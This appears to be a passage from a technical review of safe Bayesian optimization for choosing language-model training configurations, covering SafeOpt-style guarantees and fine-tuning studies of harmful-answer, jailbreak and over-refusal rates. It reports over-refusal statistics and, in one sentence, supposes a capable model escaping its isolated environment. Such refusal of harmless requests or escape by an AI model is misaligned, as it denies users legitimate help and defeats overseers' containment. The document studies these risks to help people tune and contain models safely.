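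*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) is a method for reaching safe regions that are not connected to the starting set. It relies on an engineer's ability to interrupt a robot mid-trial. The method learns the states from which a backup controller can still recover. It can then test a controller of unknown safety and switch to the backup if the robot approaches a state from which recovery is uncertain. On a real pendulum, it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell.

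This took well over 100 trials. Constrained expected improvement found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. It was faster partly because a setting let its surrogate model generalise over longer distances, but avoiding failures still clearly required more trials. A developer who can tolerate failed trials may need only a fraction as many.

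SafeOpt also chooses its trials somewhat indirectly, since the most uncertain configuration is not always the one that reveals most about its neighbours. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, look for the safe configuration whose result would say most about whether some other configuration is safe. For a trial at x and a configuration z outside the safe set, they maximise the mutual information

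I(result at x; whether z is safe)

over both x and z. This should help most when some measurements are noisier than others. Harmful-answer rates have this property: with 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.4 points at a true rate of 1% and about 1 point at 5%. The method needs no Lipschitz constant and no grid of configurations. However, Bottero and colleagues still rely on confidence intervals whose width depends on a number that users do not know.

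### The unknown number in the proof

The proofs need intervals wide enough to contain the true functions everywhere and throughout the search. A common choice that achieves this is

κ = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where R describes the size of the noise and γ is the most information that the trials so far could have yielded. B is an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown function, which mathematicians measure with its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

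If a function is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), its squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Suppose instead that the function has two bumps, with weights 10 and −10, centered on configurations so similar that their kernel value is 0.9. The function equals 1 at one configuration and −1 at the other, but its norm is about 4.5. The norm is high because the function changes abruptly between two configurations that are similar under the kernel.

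Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that nobody knows how to derive B from realistic prior knowledge. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had avoided the problem by setting κ to a guessed constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. The proof does not apply when κ is guessed. The drone experiments set κ to 2, and the pendulum experiments set it to 3.

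To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and ran every method 10,000 times on each function. In the table, an unsafe run is one with at least one unsafe trial. A final performance of 100% means the search found the best point, and 0% means it found a point exactly at the safety limit.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
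|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, κ = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The guessed constant B was safe on most functions and very unsafe on a few, and users cannot tell in advance which kind they have. Choosing a very large B does not solve this, because the intervals become so wide that the search often cannot leave its starting point. Even the correct B does not guarantee safety if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the surrogate a kernel suited to functions that vary four times more slowly than the actual ones, 12.57% of runs were unsafe.

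Trial results cannot determine B either. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that the usual curve through the data is the one with the smallest norm, so its norm can only underestimate the true one. It proposes estimating the true norm from how quickly the fit improves as data accumulate. Newer methods such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assume that the user knows the norm.

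*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) avoids the unknown B by assuming that the unknown functions are random draws from the Gaussian process itself. κ can then be calculated from the number of configurations, the number of trials and δ. For 1,000 configurations, 30 trials and δ = 5%, κ is about 6, three times the common guess of 2. But a developer cannot test the assumption, because they have only one harmful-answer function and cannot check whether it is a typical draw.

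The proof does not cover the methods that succeeded on drones and patients. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that searches using these methods are better described as cautious than as guaranteed to be safe.

### Replacing complexity with a rate of change

LoSBO, the last method in the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative. It determines safety without the surrogate. If a trial at x gave a measured value y, a new configuration x′ joins the safe set when

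y + E + L · d(x, x′) ≤ τ

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The true value at x is at most y + E, and the value at x′ can be higher by at most L · d(x, x′), so x′ must be safe. The surrogate only helps to choose which safe configuration to try next. Users can therefore set κ as they like, and a poor choice makes the search slower but not less safe.

The assumptions are now a safe start, a correct L and a correct E. These are easier to interpret than a norm, since L is the fastest rate at which harmful answers can change with a setting, but they are still hard to establish. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which no real user could do. Their tests had no unsafe runs, which confirms the proof but does not show that users can choose L well. Estimating L from trials does not help, because those trials would already have to be safe. Fiedler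 and colleagues also do not prove that LoSBO explores the whole reachable region, although it performed well in their tests.

The error bound E is a particular problem for language models. A harmful-answer rate measured on a finite set of prompts can occasionally be far from the true rate, so a developer would have to choose an E that the error rarely exceeds. Setting E at three standard errors gives about 3 points for 500 prompts and a rate near 5%. A recipe with a measured rate of 2% would then have no margin under a 5% limit. With 2,000 prompts, E falls to about 1.5 points, which leaves the recipe a margin of about 1.5 points. Differences between training seeds would use up some of that margin.

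SafeOpt and LoSBO also search over a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three settings. Fiedler and colleagues developed a version of LoSBO without a grid and tested it with up to ten settings. That number is closer to a real training recipe, but each search took 100 trials.

### When an unsafe trial does harm

A developer can train a language model on isolated machines, test it and delete it. If the model gives 45 harmful answers to 500 test requests, only an automated judge and perhaps a few staff will read them. Fiedler and colleagues describe a similar case in robotics, where a crash does no damage and is only a failed experiment. They argue that SafeOpt is then a poor choice, because accepting a few crashes allows bolder exploration and can lead to a better result. By the same reasoning, constrained search should be enough for most tuning of training recipes.

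Unsafe trials can harm people if candidate models serve real users during the search. Suppose a candidate answers 9% of harmful requests, the current model answers 4%, and 10,000 such requests arrive during the trial. The trial then causes about 500 additional harmful answers. Performance during the search also matters, because users have to use every mediocre candidate. Amani and colleagues bound the total performance loss across all trials, while SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the quality of the final choice. A developer could avoid most of the problem by testing each candidate offline and showing it to users only if it passes.

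A model can also cause harm during reinforcement learning, when it may run code, send messages or spend money through live tools. Measuring safety only on the finished model would miss this harm, so a safe search would need a measure that covers the whole training run. Simulated tools would remove the danger more directly. If live tools are unavoidable, the developer could borrow GoSafe's idea and return to an earlier version of the model when its behaviour approaches a limit. But this would not undo a message already sent, so the developer would have to check actions before the model takes them.

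In the most serious case, the model is capable enough that creating it is itself a risk, for instance because it might escape its isolated environment. Even a 1% chance of failure may then be too high. In theory, δ can be made much smaller with little drawback, since lowering it from 1% to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) only from 4.6 to 13.8. But the guarantee holds at that probability only if B, the kernel and the noise model are all correct, and nobody could be that confident that they are. For such a model, SafeOpt could make the choice of recipe more cautious, but the developer would have to rely mainly on containment and on the decision whether to train at all.

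### Whether a previous release is a safe start

The recipe of a model already in public use is an obvious starting point. The developer has tested the model, and its record with users provides further evidence about its safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics, simulation or expert knowledge can often supply a safe but mediocre starting point. A previous release is likely to be better than mediocre.

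However, the evidence concerns one model, and the developer needs a recipe that remains safe when they train again. Applying the old recipe to a new base model creates a new configuration with no safety record. Berkenkamp and colleagues add changed circumstances to the surrogate as a context. This let them raise the drone's speed on a circular course from 1 to 1.8 metres per second, using results at lower speeds to choose safe settings for higher ones. The method requires at least one known safe setting in every new context. The drone could speed up gradually, but a new base model may differ from the old one in many ways at once.

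The starting recipe also needs room below the limit. In the earlier table of four configurations, B's measured rate of 4.0% harmful answers was too close to the 5% limit to start from B. D's rate was 1.0%, with an upper bound of about 1.9% (two standard errors above the measured rate), but D refused 18% of harmless requests. Over-refusal in an isolated trial harms nobody, so a developer could start from D by applying the strict rule only to harmful answers and treating over-refusal as an ordinary constraint on the final choice. If the rate of harmful answers changed by at most half a percentage point for each percentage point change in the share of safety data, the first step could lower that share from 30% to about 24%.

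### Whether safety varies smoothly enough

That calculation depends on the rate of change, which nobody knows for most training settings. The KL coefficient β is a partial exception because KL-penalised training has the exact solution given earlier. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer under that solution. If all rewards lie within a range of one point, the log-odds of a harmful answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), change by at most 1 when 1/β changes by 1. The probability of a harmful answer therefore varies smoothly with β, and a developer can search over 1/β and model the log-odds to keep the same limit on the rate of change across the search range.

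The safe steps are still small. With an upper bound of 3% harmful answers at β = 0.1 and a limit of 5%, the developer could safely lower β only to about 0.095. If the rewards spanned ten points, the step would be about a tenth as large. A search that relied on this bound would need many training runs to cover even a small part of the published range of 0.05 to 5. The bound is also only approximate, because real training does not reach the exact solution.

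No comparable formula exists for the data mixture or the learning rate. Options such as DPO and RLHF have no natural distance between them, so a developer would need a separate safe start for each. Controlled experiments can show whether measured safety jumps as a setting changes. Where it does, a value of L estimated from smoother regions would be too low, and LoSBO could try an unsafe configuration, as SafeOpt does with a guessed κ.

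## Controlled experiments on how training settings change safety measures

A surrogate can guide a search only if it can predict the safety of untried configurations from earlier results. Most of the relevant experiments start with a model that already refuses harmful requests, then fine-tune it on harmless data such as maths problems or everyday instructions. This often weakens the refusals, by an amount that depends on the training settings. The models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger models.

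### Learning rate, batch size and training length

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025) tested how much of the damage fine-tuning does to safety comes from poor settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers, and then gave it 520 harmful requests. When they used settings from earlier work, 83 responses (15.96%) were unsafe according to a keyword test for refusal phrases. They then varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update). The best combination cut the unsafe responses to 24 (4.62%) without any safety data. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

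Tuning also helped two other models. It helped much less against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Settings | Harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Default | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Default | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0 |
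| Phi-3 3B | Default | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9 |
| Phi-3 3B | Tuned | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6 |

Only the tuned Llama model would meet a 5% limit on answers to direct harmful requests, and no model comes near a 5% limit on jailbreaks. Scores on harmless prompts fell by 5 to 9 points, so some of the safety gain may come from models refusing more prompts of every kind.

Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning harms safety more when the learning rate exceeds a threshold. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless examples of a kind that tends to weaken refusals. Above a learning rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, the harmfulness of the model's answers rose to a plateau. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, compared 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 2 × 10⁻⁴ on three models and seven tasks. For all three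 models and most tasks, the higher rate increased attack success (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response) more. It also generally gave better task accuracy, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would tend to choose the less safe setting.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) give the most detailed account of these settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions. For each task they tried seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and three batch sizes, with three random seeds per combination. They measured the gain on the new task and the average decline across nine existing abilities, including refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks. Forgetting increased with the learning rate and became severe beyond a critical rate. At the highest rate, scores on free-form tests, including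 both safety tests, fell by 20 to 49 points on average, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8.

Two plausible training settings can produce very different results. Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. It gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 points on average across five other tests, two of which measured safety. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the other tests.

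The effect of batch size is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues associated small batches with less safety, especially at high learning rates. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20. Joshi and colleagues found that, below the critical learning rate, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without extra forgetting. Batch size also changes the number of updates, which complicates interpretation. Two passes through the 2,674 chemistry examples take 334 updates at a batch size of 16 and 84 at 64. A developer could therefore include both batch size and the number of updates as inputs to the surrogate.

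The effect of training length also depends on the learning rate. Kim and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, unsafe responses stayed frequent however long they trained. At a lower rate, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with similar helpfulness.

An easily computed warning sign that a model has become less safe would save many safety tests, but the evidence for one is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to be less safe. However, Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor any of several measures of weight change distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. For now, developers have to test each candidate model directly.

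### Choosing under a forgetting limit

Joshi and colleagues also chose the configuration with the largest gain on the new task among those that lost at most 2 points on average across the older abilities. This limit allowed a gain of 34.6 points on chemistry but only 7.3 on the bar exam.

The exact limit can greatly affect the best gain available. The study also tested self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that is given the correct answers. With this method, raising the limit from 2 to 3 points increased the best bar-exam gain from 8.6 to 18.5.

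The nine-test average can hide a large drop in one measure of safety. On the bar exam, the study's preferred standard fine-tuning configuration for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reduced the average from 66.1 to 60.8, while resistance to jailbreaks fell from 32.8% to 15.2%. A developer who cares about jailbreaks therefore needs a separate limit for them.

To save training runs, Joshi and colleagues designed a simple search. It starts in the middle of the list of learning rates at the smallest batch size. If the model has lost more than 2 points, the search moves to lower rates, and otherwise to higher ones. It then tries a larger batch size at the best learning rate found. They tested the search on the completed experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, where it needed four of the 21 configurations for each task. On two tasks it found the configuration with the highest sum of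 gain and retention, and on the third its choice fell 2.7 points short of the highest sum.

This search works because forgetting rises fairly steadily with the learning rate. A surrogate can also use this trend. Data mixtures have no such simple order.

### Data mixture

The choice of harmless training data can affect safety as much as the learning rate. Kim and colleagues used the same training method on three public instruction datasets and found that the share of unsafe responses was 15.96% after training on Dolly, 18.46% after Alpaca, and 0% after 15,000 examples from Orca. The model trained on Orca was also more helpful than the one trained on Dolly.

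Developers often train models on refusals for safety, then add other data to limit over-refusal. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied this balance for a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to legitimate requests, and raised the share of general instruction data from 10% to 60% in six steps. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at 10% general data to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request with up to 30% general data, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them with 40% or more.

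Over-refusal fell by a large amount, but the final rise is weak evidence that the curve turns back up. Each point used only 34 harmless requests, of which the models refused 11, 2 and 4. The released model used almost the same mixture, with 48.3% general data, and also refused 4 of the 34. Total training data also grew from about 2,000 examples to 4,500 across the scan, so the share of general data was not the only thing that changed.

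Larger tests support the choice of a mixture near the middle. The released model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The 280 helpful answers also seem to matter, since an earlier version with 145 of them and 48.7% general data refused 8 of the 34 harmless requests.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, ran a broader comparison on five models that can write Arabic. They trained the models on harmless instructions mixed with refusals of harmful requests, then tested each model on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. Each table cell gives over-refusal first, then the share of harmful requests refused. Fanar's figures for the 70/30 mixture come from a version saved after 300 training updates.

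| Harmless / refusal examples | ALLaM 7B | Fanar 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19 / 86 | 29 / 75 | 11 / 80 | 10 / 71 | 8 / 70 |
| 95 / 5 | 18 / 92 | 9 / 79 | 26 / 93 | 23 / 92 | 19 / 92 |
| 80 / 20 | 26 / 95 | 13 / 87 | 35 / 96 | 32 / 96 | 28 / 96 |
| 70 / 30 | 28 / 95 | 13 / 88 | 36 / 95 | 35 / 96 | 31 / 96 |

Suppose a developer accepts up to 20% over-refusal and wants the model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests. The 95/5 mixture then meets both requirements for ALLaM and Qwen2.5 7B. With this mixture, Llama and Qwen2.5 3B refuse too many harmless requests and might need even fewer refusals in training. Fanar refuses too few harmful requests and needs more refusals in training.

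When the training data contained no harmless examples, over-refusal passed 80% within 10 updates for three models and within 30 for the other two. So over-refusal rises fairly slowly as the share of refusals in the training data grows from 5% to 30%, but must rise steeply somewhere between 30% and 100%.

The effect of training length also varied by model. With the 70/30 mixture, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 40% after 50 updates to 19% after 200. Over the same period, Qwen2.5 7B's over-refusal rose from 26% to 40%, then fell to 33% at update 313.

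These results are better evidence of differences between models than of the exact effect of the ratio. Zbib and colleagues did not equalise the amount of training across ratios. They also compared several orders of the training files, but the software reshuffled the data, so the order in training may not have changed as intended. Even so, over-refusal ranged from 12% to 26% across five ALLaM runs with the 80/20 mixture. A surrogate whose only input is the ratio would have to model this spread as noise.

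Adding safety data can make a model less safe. For every 100 task examples, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example drawn at random from one of two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives attack success averaged over the seven tasks.

| Model | No safety data | 1% Aegis | 1% BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 50.1% |
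| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 88.3% |

Task accuracy generally changed by less than about 2%, so a performance test would have revealed little about the change in safety. The effect also depended on the task. With BeaverTails, attack success on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 79% when the task was a common-sense reasoning test, but barely changed when the task was translation.

The likely cause is the content of the safety examples. Guan and colleagues also found that adding more BeaverTails examples could make Llama 2 slightly more harmful, while adding more from another safety dataset made it progressively safer. They suggest that many BeaverTails responses are neutral and do not clearly refuse.

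When Zhang and colleagues instead selected BeaverTails refusals to requests the model handled badly, attack success fell to 13.7% for Llama 3 and 12.3% for Qwen2.5. In a separate scan of mixing ratios for maths training, a little Aegis data cut attack success sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. Developers should therefore either treat dataset quality as part of the configuration or settle on a dataset before searching over its share of the training mix.

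### The KL coefficient

There is less evidence on how the KL coefficient β affects safety. Zbib and colleagues trained with DPO at β = 0.1 and tried no other value, and Menezes and colleagues report two rounds of DPO at the same value. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* says that, in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the safety effects of a KL constraint lack both theory and empirical validation.

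In their reinforcement learning experiments, Joshi and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0 for one combination of model and task and to 0.05 for three others. The average drop in scores on older abilities, which included two safety tests in every case, stayed below 2 points throughout. This suggests that a KL penalty is not always necessary to prevent forgetting, but the models and tasks also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of β.

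In DPO, the effect of β is also hard to separate from the size and number of updates. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss for one pair is −ln s(βΔ), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The strength with which this pair pushes Δ upwards is

β / (1 + exp(βΔ))

At the start Δ is zero, so the push is β/2. Under plain gradient descent, doubling β has the same initial effect as doubling the learning rate. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which removes most of this effect. The push weakens as βΔ grows and falls below a tenth of its initial strength when βΔ is about 3, which means a Δ of 3 at β = 1 and 30 at β = 0.1. A lower β lets training move the model further, but with a short run or a small learning rate, training may end long before that matters. A developer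 should therefore vary β and the learning rate together.

A good training score does not guarantee any change in behaviour. In one of the DPO runs by Menezes and colleagues, βΔ reached about 1.03, so Δ was about 10.3. Training had therefore raised the likelihood of the preferred refusals relative to the rejected answers by a factor of roughly 30,000. Yet when generating its own responses, the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The training score compares two given responses and does not measure how the model begins its own answer, which its behaviour depends on. A search over training configurations should therefore use generated answers to measure safety.

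DPO can also shift refusal rates in opposite directions in different models. After Zbib and colleagues applied it to models already fine-tuned on mixed data, Qwen2.5 7B's over-refusal fell from 18.6% to 13.7% and its refusal of harmful requests fell from 92.4% to 89.5%. For Llama 3, both rates rose, to 31.3% and 96.2% respectively. With another set of preference pairs, two Llama runs that differed only in the intended order of the data ended with over-refusal of 29.5% and 74.8%. Each order was run only once, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but a surrogate would have failed to predict one result from the other.

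### Reward weights

The choice of reward can unintentionally change safety. Latif and colleagues tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On one set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 25.7% after code, 35.1% after maths and 55.7% after general tasks. It was 20.2% after training on a mixture of objectives and 39.0% for the base model, before reinforcement learning. The data changed along with the reward, so these figures do not isolate the effect of reward weights, but they show how much safety can change when the weights favour one objective over another.

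*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) explains why simple weights can mislead when a reward combines several components. Each component tracks answer quality only up to some point, and increasing it further makes the answers worse. That point also depends on how the components are correlated, so a developer cannot safely tune each weight alone.

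Some penalty weights are much easier to set than others. *AsFT* (2025) adds a penalty for moving the model's parameters out of a narrow safe region during fine-tuning. Any penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 greatly reduced harmful outputs while preserving task performance. The method also worked over a wider range of learning rates than two methods that add safety data, whose harmful scores rose rapidly outside a narrow range. Choosing such a method before the search could give the surrogate a smoother function to learn.

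### Unavoidable trade-offs and poor settings

If fine-tuning always damages safety, anyone choosing a training configuration can only decide how much damage to accept. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits for two safety-aware fine-tuning strategies. In its framework, the trade-off between safety and capability depends on data similarity, context overlap and the shape of the alignment loss. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, attribute much of the damage to poor optimisation.

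The two positions are largely compatible. A limit on the trade-off describes the best achievable combinations of safety and capability, and a default recipe may fall short of them. The default fell short in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where other settings made the model both safer and more helpful on MT-Bench.

Kim and colleagues improved on the tuned settings by also averaging the model's weights during training, starting the average from the original model. Llama 2 then answered 2.5% of direct harmful requests and 37.3% of jailbreaks, while its score on harmless prompts stayed at 80.0, so the earlier drop to 74.8 was avoidable. But a trade-off appeared when they gave the older weights more influence. Unsafe responses, as measured by the keyword test, fell from 2.7% to zero, and the MT-Bench score fell from 4.33 to 3.29.

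The bar-exam results from Joshi and colleagues show a trade-off that tuning did not remove. Standard fine-tuning could gain 23.3 points while losing 9.9 points on older abilities, but it gained only 7.3 points when that loss was limited to 3 points. On chemistry, by contrast, accepting a gain 2.2 points below the largest reduced forgetting by 7.1 points. A search should find improvements like the one on chemistry early. After that, the developer's choice of limit will matter more than the search method.

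Fine-tuning did not always seriously damage safety in these experiments, but a small loss may be unavoidable. A model that gives no unsafe responses to 520 requests could still have a true unsafe response rate of about 0.6%, and jailbreaks may reveal damage that direct requests miss.

### The surface a surrogate has to fit

The learning rate is the most promising setting to model with a surrogate because safety mostly declines as the rate rises, and a developer can search it on a logarithmic scale. However, safety drops sharply past a threshold. A standard Gaussian process assumes that scores change about equally fast everywhere, so a surrogate fitted only to low learning rates will be too confident about higher ones. In isolated training, the developer can include a few high rates in the first trials to locate the drop.

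Safe Bayesian optimization cannot explore this way, and its assumptions look doubtful for data mixtures. The earlier SafeOpt example assumed that one percentage point of safety data changes the rate of harmful answers by at most half a point. With BeaverTails, the first percentage point raised Llama 3's attack success by 39 points. A developer who estimated the rate of change from Aegis would have expected a modest change but ended up with an unsafe model.

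The surrogate should also allow curves that rise and fall as data shares change. The Manacá scan is too small to establish such a curve, but the Aegis results and the changes in over-refusal during training also suggest one. For some datasets, adding more safety data does not always help.

Interactions between settings make the search require more trials. The effect of training length depends on the learning rate, and the effect of safety data depends on both its source and the main task, so a developer can't study the settings one at a time and add their effects together. The surrogate needs trials that vary several settings together, which is a reason to keep the number of settings small.

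Results from one model can still help with another, at least within a family. For standard fine-tuning on the three tasks, Joshi and colleagues selected learning rates of 3, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 3, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the 14-billion-parameter version, all with the same batch size. Searching on the smaller model first would have worked well in this case. The Arabic results give much less reason to transfer a data mixture between families, since the same 95/5 mixture raised Llama's over-refusal by 16 points and lowered Fanar's by 20.

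Some of the variation in safety results will remain unpredictable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprising variance in these results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. Before a search, a developer could train one configuration several times to measure this variation. If it is as large as the differences between configurations, a more elaborate surrogate will not help, and the developer would do better to repeat runs of a few promising configurations.

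## Searches over language model configurations scored on performance

Bayesian optimization already works on language model training when the only aim is a higher score. Researchers have used it to choose data mixtures, learning rates and the settings of whole post-training pipelines, and it has usually beaten default settings and random search. None of the searches below limits a safety measure, but they show roughly how many trials a search needs, how much compute the trials take and how to reduce that compute.

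### A benchmark built from real training runs

Comparing search methods fairly requires repeating each search several times, which few researchers can afford to do on real language models. Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues (2026), in *Bolt*, replaced training runs with emulators, small neural networks that predict a configuration's score. Their benchmark, BoLT, draws on more than 20,000 real evaluations. Querying an emulator takes almost no time, so anyone can run a 200-trial search repeatedly.

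One group of search problems involves choosing seven settings for fine-tuning Qwen3 models on maths questions. The fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The settings are the learning rate, the batch size and five choices about the added weights, such as how many layers receive them. The score is accuracy on 500 maths problems. Another group involves choosing the shares of instruction-following, maths and code data in each of two training stages. The shares in each stage sum to one, so only four of the six can be chosen freely.

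Chew and colleagues tested the emulators on configurations they had not used to fit them. For the seven settings on the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.94, where 1 means identical order. For data mixtures it was 0.72 to 0.78, so the benchmark's conclusions about mixtures are less secure.

Each search had 10 initial trials and then up to 200 more, and Chew and colleagues averaged the results over five repetitions. On the seven settings, the best methods were noisy expected improvement, which Letham and colleagues had developed for Facebook's experiments, and two information-based methods called MES and GIBBON. Methods that use a Gaussian process generally beat standard tuning tools that do not. Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible function from the surrogate and tries that function's best point, led for the first 25 trials. A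 developer who can run only 20 trials might therefore prefer a different method from one who can run 200. On data mixtures scored by a single number, noisy expected improvement did best.

The benchmark also tests whether a search should account for noise that varies between mixtures. Chew and colleagues estimated the noise for 50 mixtures from five repeated evaluations of each, and found that maths scores varied most when the first stage had a lot of maths data and little instruction data. A surrogate given the true noise level at every mixture beat one that assumed constant noise. A surrogate that had to learn the noise level, as a developer's normally would, did only marginally better than the constant-noise version. For safety measures, the part of the noise that comes from using a finite number of prompts can be calculated from the harmful-answer rate, so the surrogate only has to learn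 the variation between training runs.

In the other problems, the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. A harmful-answer rate near 5%, measured on 500 prompts, has a standard error about ten times as large. BoLT's rankings of search methods therefore come from much less noisy measurements than a safety search would have.

In a third group of problems, the search covers 5,014 prompts, each described by between 128 and 768 numbers. Most standard acquisition functions did no better than random search when they ran one trial at a time, while methods that stayed close to the best prompt so far did far better. Tuning a recipe with hundreds of separately weighted data sources could run into the same difficulty.

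Chew and colleagues list constrained optimization and the weighting of RLHF rewards as future extensions. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, none of its ten problems set a limit on a second score, so researchers could not use it as released to compare constrained methods on language models. They could already use its data to build a simple constrained problem, such as maximising maths accuracy while keeping instruction following above a set minimum. A safety version would need harmful-answer and over-refusal scores for thousands of trained models, which the benchmark does not include.

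### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

A developer can save compute by stopping most runs early and predicting how they would have ended. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, do this with a method called JoBS. It chooses the shares of nine data sources and ten LoRA settings together. In their main experiments a full run took 1,000 training steps and the total budget was 50,000 steps, enough for 50 full runs. JoBS spent it as follows:

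1. It trained 30 spread-out configurations in full and recorded their scores after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 1,000 steps.
2. It fitted a small neural network to predict the final score from the configuration and the four early scores.
3. It used the remaining 20,000 steps for 200 runs of 100 steps each, and gave the surrogate the predicted final scores as if they were noisy measurements.

The search thus tried 230 configurations instead of 50. Some data mixtures suited the task so badly that performance fell during training, so the predictor has to handle runs that get worse as well as runs that improve. Some older early-stopping methods assume steady improvement and cannot represent such declines.

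More full runs make the predictor more accurate but leave less money for the search. Let C be the total budget in steps, F the length of a full run, h the length of a short one and N the number of full runs. Chen and colleagues show that the average shortfall from the best configuration grows no faster than

√(h / (C − NF − h)) · [B√γ + (k/√N) · √(γ² + γ ln(1/δ))]

As in the theory of safe search, B is a bound on the function's complexity, γ is the information that the trials could yield, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The constant k sets the size of the predictor's error. The first factor rises with N because fewer short runs remain, while the k/√N term falls. If the predictor's error dominates and γ stays fixed, it is best to spend half the budget on full runs, which here means 25 of them. If γ can vary, Chen and colleagues put the best number between 25 and 35, and 30 worked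 best in their experiments. They assumed the 1/√N rate after looking at the predictor's errors and did not derive it.

On a test of school maths problems, JoBS raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B to 86.0%, compared with 71.9% for the default configuration and 75.2% for the best combination of separate data-selection and model-tuning methods. In plots for six tasks, it also ended ahead of ordinary Bayesian optimization and two multi-fidelity methods, which combine trials that use little compute with trials that use more. But on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, JoBS reached 72.1%, below the 74.7% reached by Bayesian optimization of the model settings with training data chosen for diversity. The paper also gives two sets of results for JoBS that differ by up to five points on the same task, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

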